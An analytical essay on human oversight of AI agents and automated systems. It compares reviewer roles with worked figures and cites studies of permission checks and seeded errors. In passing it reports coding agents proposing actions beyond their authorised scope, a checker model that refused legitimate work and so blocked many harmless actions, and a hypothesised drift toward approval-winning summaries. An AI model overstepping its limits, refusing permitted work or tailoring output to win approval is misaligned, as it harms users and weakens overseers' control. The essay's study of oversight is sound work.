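| Awareness of over-reliance | Instructions meant to keep her alert, but no effective check on her attention |
| Power to override and stop | Immediate control through the steering wheel |
| Competence and training | At least three weeks of training, with written and driving tests |
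| Support | No second operator, and rare checks by managers |

On a quick reading, Uber could have met most of these requirements. The gaps are in awareness and support, which are the hardest to verify. Making reviewers aware of automation bias would also probably change little, because the 2010 review of automation research found that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

Article 14 could be read more strictly, because it requires systems to allow *effective* oversight that aims to prevent or reduce risk. On that reading, a regulator could ask a deployer for detection rates as well as training certificates. But Shojaei and colleagues found that guidance on human oversight remains limited, and that the EU's medical device rules only partly cover such oversight.

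Their own example, a system that reads prostate scans, shows why more guidance would help. When the system is confident that a patient has no significant cancer, it issues the final diagnosis itself. It sends only the remaining scans to radiologists, so they never see the confident diagnoses and cannot override them. A hospital could check a random sample of those diagnoses and follow up patients who later developed cancer, but someone has to decide how large the sample should be and what results would justify stopping the system.

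### When data protection law counts a person as involved

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone a loan. An organisation might try to avoid the restriction by having an employee nominally sign off on each decision.

Under guidance that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, human involvement in a decision must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. If employees routinely apply the software's result without influencing it, the decision still counts as solely automated.

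In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended this reasoning in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. A bank employee's final signature therefore doesn't necessarily take the process outside Article 22.

These rules give employers a legal reason to find out whether reviewers affect outcomes. Employers could test this by planting wrong decisions for reviewers to catch, provided that reviewers see the complete files and the planted decisions never affect real applicants. Counting how often reviewers disagree with the software is not enough, because someone who rejected decisions at random would also seem to be involved.

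### Can an oversight requirement make things worse?

The legal scholar Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies on government algorithms and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them. The rules may still make a flawed algorithm acceptable, because officials can promise that a person will catch its mistakes. When that person fails, the agency and the company that supplied the algorithm can avoid responsibility.

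The Tempe crash fits much of this argument, although Uber was not a government agency. Uber had chosen not to use emergency braking when it could only make a crash less severe, and relied on the operator instead. Having a person in the car helped to justify this gap in the system. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

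She still bears some blame, because she could have left the streaming app closed and the road was in plain view. According to Sterz and colleagues, her responsibility also depends on self-control, which the job made harder by leaving her alone with so little to do. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the car as the probable cause and Uber's poor management of safety as a contributing cause. One can accept both findings and still doubt that punishing her would make the next operator more attentive.

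To fix this, Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify doing so and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public could review its case.

One reply is that oversight need not depend on one person. Gaube and colleagues agree that human oversight cannot deal with every risk, and they treat it as one part of a larger system of safeguards. They propose at least three layers, in which some people correct individual outputs, developers look for patterns and redesign the system, and compliance officers enforce legal obligations. More layers would have helped in Tempe only if the people in them had done their jobs. Uber's managers already had the videos, so adding another manager who never watched them would have created a second oversight role in name only.

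Another reply is that people sometimes oversee AI well. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists working with AI found more cancers without more false alarms, and they did not simply accept its results. This is evidence against the view that people can never improve on an algorithm, but it also supports Green's demand for evidence, because researchers tested the arrangement before recommending it. The oversight job given to the 1,053 testers would have failed such a test, since they approved most of the dangerous commands.

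Some reasons to involve people have little to do with detecting errors. Someone who was refused a loan may want to explain her circumstances to a person who can change the decision. If the reviewer has time to listen and the power to act, Green's argument is weaker against this kind of review than when an organisation offers human review as proof that an unreliable system is safe.

Researchers could test whether oversight rules make officials more willing to adopt bad systems. They could give two groups of officials the same description of an algorithm, including its error rate, and tell only one group that an employee would approve every decision. If that group accepted the algorithm more often, researchers could also tell a third group how many errors the employee caught. If acceptance then fell back, publishing reviewers' detection rates would be a fairly cheap protection against the false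 reassurance that worries Green.

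## Four oversight roles compared on one worked example

Green proposes that organisations show their oversight works before relying on it. A trial takes months, but an organisation can first estimate how many harmful actions a person in each possible oversight role would stop.

Suppose the online shop's agents now issue refunds, change orders and edit customer accounts. They propose 1,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and two reviewers each have six hours a day to oversee the agents. These figures are assumptions, as are all the rates below that do not come from a named study.

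### Two people and 1,000 actions

The shop could make the two reviewers approvers, who rule on every action before it runs. Their combined twelve hours would give them 43 seconds for each of the 1,000 actions. Their detection rate could resemble that of the 1,053 testers, who refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each approver would see 500 actions, with an average of 0.5 harmful actions among the first 50 and 4.5 among the rest, and so would catch 0.5 × 17% + 4.5 × 5%, or 0.31. Together the two would catch an average of about 0.6 of the 10 harmful actions, and on slightly more than half of days they would catch none. Even if more rest kept their detection rate at 17% all day, they would catch an average of only 1.7.

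As exception reviewers, they would read the agents' plans and decide on 40 actions held back by an automated check. They would have 18 minutes per action, including the time spent reading plans. If 8 of the 10 harmful actions are among the 40 and the reviewers catch 70% of those, they would stop 5.6. They could stop more than 8 only if a plan revealed one of the other 2, and the estimate assumes that none does.

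As auditors, they would examine a random sample of 50 actions each day, after the agents had carried them out. The sample would contain an average of 0.5 harmful actions, and none on three days in five. Auditing is a way to estimate the error rate. After 20 working days the auditors would have examined 1,000 actions, and if 10 were harmful, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 0.5% to 1.8%. A sample of that size would reveal a jump from 1% to 3% but not a drift from 1% to 1.3%. The estimate depends on the auditors recognising every harmful action they examine.

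Agent managers, the last role, do the exception reviewer's job and also set the agents' limits, do some of the work unaided and learn how their decisions turned out. They can also change the agents' instructions and the check. If these added duties take five of the 12 hours, 10.5 minutes remain for each held action. Suppose the detection rate on held actions falls to 65% as a result.

| | Actions examined a day | Time for each | Harmful actions caught, of 10 |
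|---|---|---|---|
| Approvers | 1,000 | 43 seconds | 0.6 |
| Exception reviewers | 40 | 18 minutes | 5.6 |
| Auditors | 50, afterwards | 14 minutes | 0.5 at most |
| Agent managers | 40 | 10.5 minutes | 5.2, before any prevention |

The managers catch slightly fewer harmful actions than the exception reviewers, but their changes to the rules may also prevent some, which the table doesn't count. If they prevent one of the 10, they catch 4.7 of the remaining nine and 4.3 get through, compared with 4.4 for the exception reviewers. Preventing one harmful action a day would therefore make up for the five hours.

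### What each job asks of people

| | Approvers | Exception reviewers | Auditors | Agent managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demands | High volume, 1 in 100 harmful | Harder decisions, 1 in 5 harmful | Steady, with no agent waiting | Hard decisions and competing duties |
| Autonomy | Almost none | Some choice of order and method | High | High |
| Completeness | A yes or no | Plans and checking | Checking only | Goals, plans, checking and some execution |
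| Feedback | A confirmed click | Little, unless the shop adds it | Little, unless the shop reports later outcomes | Regular news of outcomes |
| Skill | Likely to fade | Practised on hard cases only | Practised on finished work | Practised on whole cases |
| Cost | 12 hours and 1,000 delays | 12 hours, 40 delays and the check | 4 to 12 hours, and the harm has happened | 12 hours, 40 delays, the check and training |

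The check changes the share of reviewed actions that are harmful, as well as the number reviewed. Risk scores had a similar effect for the second readers in the Swedish mammography trial. An exception reviewer encounters a harmful action about four times a day, so she has a reason to keep looking.

The managers' job comes closest to a complete task but is also the easiest to overload. A team of two could take turns, with one person clearing the queue while the other works on limits and outcomes, much like the separate layers of oversight that Gaube and colleagues propose. For outcomes, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests recording whether a defect was found during review, after review or only in production. The managers could then see at which stage each defect was missed.

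A busy shop would probably drop unaided work first. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, explain why with an economic model of an organisation that decides how much practice to pay for. A better automated checker makes human skill less valuable on ordinary days, so the organisation pays for less practice. In their illustration, the organisation with the best checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works but only 21.5% when it first fails. With the weakest checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. They chose the model's values and did not measure any workers, but the incentive is plausible.

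Some regulators make this decision for the employer. Gan and Gan note that a licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to stay on active status. Nobody knows the equivalent minimum for refunds. If the shop's check failed, even well-practised managers could not review 1,000 actions in a day, so the shop should stop the agents until the check works again.

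### Where the ranking changes

The exception reviewers catch more harmful actions than the approvers only if the check holds back at least about 9% of them, or 0.9 of the 10. The reviewers catch 70% of what the check holds back, and 70% of 0.9 is about 0.6, the number the approvers catch.

Some automated checks do perform that badly, at least on difficult tests. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave three coding agents tasks such as deleting old files, often without saying whose files the agents could delete. The agents' automated checks let through 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond what the task allowed. When the researchers added a statement of the limits to each request and submitted the same actions again, the checks let through 8% to 26%.

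| Share of harmful actions the check misses | Held back, of 10 | Caught by exception reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (best check, limits stated) | 9.2 | 6.4 |
| 20% (assumed above) | 8 | 5.6 |
| 26% (worst result, limits stated) | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| 54% (best check, limits unstated) | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| 93% (worst check, limits unstated) | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The approvers come out slightly ahead in the last row. The table also contains the best evidence for the managers' job of writing down the limits. When each agent repeated 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action, whereas stronger models and extra context did not reliably prevent such actions. However, Yang and colleagues took the stated limits from the benchmark's answer key, and a real shop's rules would have gaps.

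People also have to write rules that decide in advance whether an action is allowed. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Some decided on each action individually. Others first wrote a rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". The rule-writers blocked about 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% among people who decided on each action. The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then mostly approved the actions when asked. Their "never" rules blocked every overreach action they covered.

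If the approvers matched that 60%, they would overtake the exception reviewers, since they only need to catch more than 56%. Scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports an even higher rate: players of an online game about approving agents' commands caught about two-thirds of threats across 40,000 plays. But people playing a game about threats expect threats, and more than a third of the actions in Yan's study were overreach. An approver at the shop would see one harmful action in 100, for six hours a day. I would not expect her to do as well, though neither study tested those conditions.

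The assumed 70% also needs checking. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests. One group saw a short description of the next action. Another also saw the original restriction, the relevant history and a statement of the combined effect, for example that an attachment built from raw invoice rows would go to the auditor. This group still had to judge whether that broke the restriction. The first group approved 55% of unsafe requests, while the second approved 24% and refused the other 76%.

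The participants took 33 seconds over a typical decision, less than the 43 seconds the approvers have, so lack of time alone does not make the approvers' job unworkable. But half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, and each person made only 12 decisions. If the lower share of unsafe requests in the shop's queue raised reviewers' threshold for flagging one by half a standard deviation, the detection rate would fall from 76% to about 58%, and the exception reviewers would catch 4.6 harmful actions instead of 5.6.

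### An inventory of remedies

Mitchell and colleagues expect people to get worse at any of these jobs over time. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", because relying on agents weakens the attention and skill that review requires. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which a tired reviewer approves fluent summaries, and developers who treat approvals as a sign of success then train agents to produce more of them. The colonoscopy studies suggest that loss of skill is less certain than they claim, and the feedback loop is still a hypothesis. But the possibility of such a loop gives developers a reason to compare approvals with an independent measure of quality before training on them.

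Their paper sorts possible remedies into six groups. The last column draws on research described here and in earlier sections.

| Group | Examples | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Recording one's own view before seeing the agent's | Tested in short experiments, with mixed results |
| Decision design | Limits, automated checks, batch review, clearer screens | Tested for limits, checks and screens, but not over months |
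| Behavioural monitoring | Tracking review times, planting errors, auditing decisions | Airports use planted threats; review time alone can mislead |
| Training and exercises | Unaided work, lessons in spotting one's own fatigue | Brief manual work helped in a flight simulator; training has not prevented automation bias |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation, shared shifts | A fixed limit on sessions did not improve detection at an airport; rotating between agents is untested |
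| Role design | Expert reviewers with no stake in approval and no output targets | Skilled programmers caught more faults; no trial with reviewers of agents |

Friction has the longest record in research on AI advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three friction measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier research in which the most effective versions were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. The shop could use friction only for large payments.

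Batch review means looking at related actions together, which might have exposed the 300 refunds after Monday's storm. But reviewers could also sign off on a batch without opening it, as Cigna's doctors did, so the software should make them open it before they can approve it.

Mitchell and colleagues present two of their monitoring ideas as new. One is to track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. The other is to track whether an agent's summaries become more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers tire. The first would be easy to try, since most review software already logs what people open.

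The group on role design covers expertise, conflicts of interest and incentives, but surprisingly omits the authority to repair the agent, even though the factory trials provide stronger evidence for it than there is for almost anything in the inventory. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend using several remedies together, because breaks, audits and planted errors still work when a reviewer's judgment is failing. That is sensible, but nobody has tested a whole package. The agent managers' job is such a package, so its advantage in the example is also a prediction.

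### What seeded errors can measure

Suppose a reviewer catches 17 of 20 seeded errors, or 85%. The 95% interval runs from roughly 64% to 95%, so she may catch nearly all errors or miss a third of them. If she catches 13 of the next 20, chance could easily explain the drop. Estimating her rate to within five percentage points would take about 200 seeded errors.

The exception reviewers could each receive one seeded error a day. That would take about 5% of the team's time and raise the harmful share of the queue from 20% to 24%, which would hardly change the job. But each reviewer would need a month to see 20 seeded errors and ten months to see 200. The shop could measure approvers much faster by planting 20 errors among one day's 1,000 actions, but this would nearly triple the share of harmful actions. People catch more faults when faults are common, so the score would overstate how well approvers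 detect errors in ordinary work. An employer can use this effect by seeding errors permanently, as airports do by inserting images of threats into X-ray scans, but it should not report the result as the detection rate for ordinary work.

The score also depends on where the shop plants the errors. Errors placed in the exception reviewers' queue test only the reviewers, who would score 70% in the example. Errors placed among all 1,000 actions also test the check, and the score would be 56%. The shop needs both figures to know which part to fix. Either way, its software must block any planted error that a reviewer approves, so that the test doesn't cause real harm.

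Planted errors may not be the same kinds of errors that occur in real work. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems look for them. Together they found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People may differ from AI systems in what they miss, but an employer that plants only wrong amounts and wrong customers will not find out whether its reviewers notice a missing step.

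Reviewers can also game the measure. They may learn to recognise seeded items or warn each other about them. If the shop pays a bonus for each seeded item caught, they may reject everything doubtful. Counting false alarms deals with this over-rejection, and fresh examples based on real incidents make seeded items harder to recognise or warn others about.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. They suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. But an ordinary reviewer who gets one seeded error a day and catches 70% of them would miss one about three days in ten, so retraining her each time would mostly punish bad luck. It would be better for each reviewer to see her own results and for managers to see the team's total, with a written agreement on how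 they may use it. Managers could still identify a badly designed job, though they might take longer to identify one person who had stopped reading.

### Should people approve single actions at all?

The strongest case for removing people from single-action approval comes from the exception reviewers' figures. If the shop blocked all 40 held actions, it would stop the 8 harmful ones. The reviewers stop 5.6 of those and release the other 2.4, but they also allow up to 32 sound actions to go ahead. If releasing a harmful action costs the shop more than about 13 times as much as blocking a sound one, the shop loses money by having people decide, even before counting their wages.

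Wrong blocks can also be minor setbacks. When the check in Anthropic's coding agent blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to proceed. In the company's tests on 10,000 of its employees' real actions, the full check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. The 1,053 testers also showed that people add little to the check. Frequent prompts can lead people to switch protection off, and Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted the automated check for that reason. Removing a signature given without real review would at least stop anyone from believing that a person had looked.

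In some places, the volume of activity may determine which oversight role people can perform. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that Anthropic's internal monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. They consider this dangerous because the remaining human reviewers see mostly what other AI systems pass on to them.

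An automated check can only apply limits that somebody has set. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions that Yang and colleagues studied, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. Even a very intelligent check could not reliably supply a rule that existed only in somebody's head. The shop's check cannot require a phone call for refunds above €200 until a person with authority sets that rule.

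Someone must also judge exceptions. Anthropic's full check missed 17% of a small set of real actions that went too far. In most of the misses the company examined, the check detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. The user is the obvious person to ask about consent. Anthropic's agent stops and turns to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

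This reply is a persuasive defense of the agent managers' job, but not of the approvers'. It only partly defends the exception reviewers' job, because someone asked about an exception may just say yes, as most of Yan's rule-writers did. The shop could leave held actions blocked by default and have people release only those with a good reason to run. For the largest payments, it could require both reviewers to agree before a release. If they judged independently, they would release 9% of harmful actions instead of 30%, although two colleagues looking at the same screen are unlikely to be fully independent.

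People are also needed to notice when the check itself goes wrong. Yang and colleagues replaced the model behind one product's check with a stronger one, and missed out-of-scope actions fell from 10 of 24 to one. But the new model refused to answer whenever the product asked it to reason about an action, and the product treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134, which someone who counted only the out-of-scope actions stopped would have missed.
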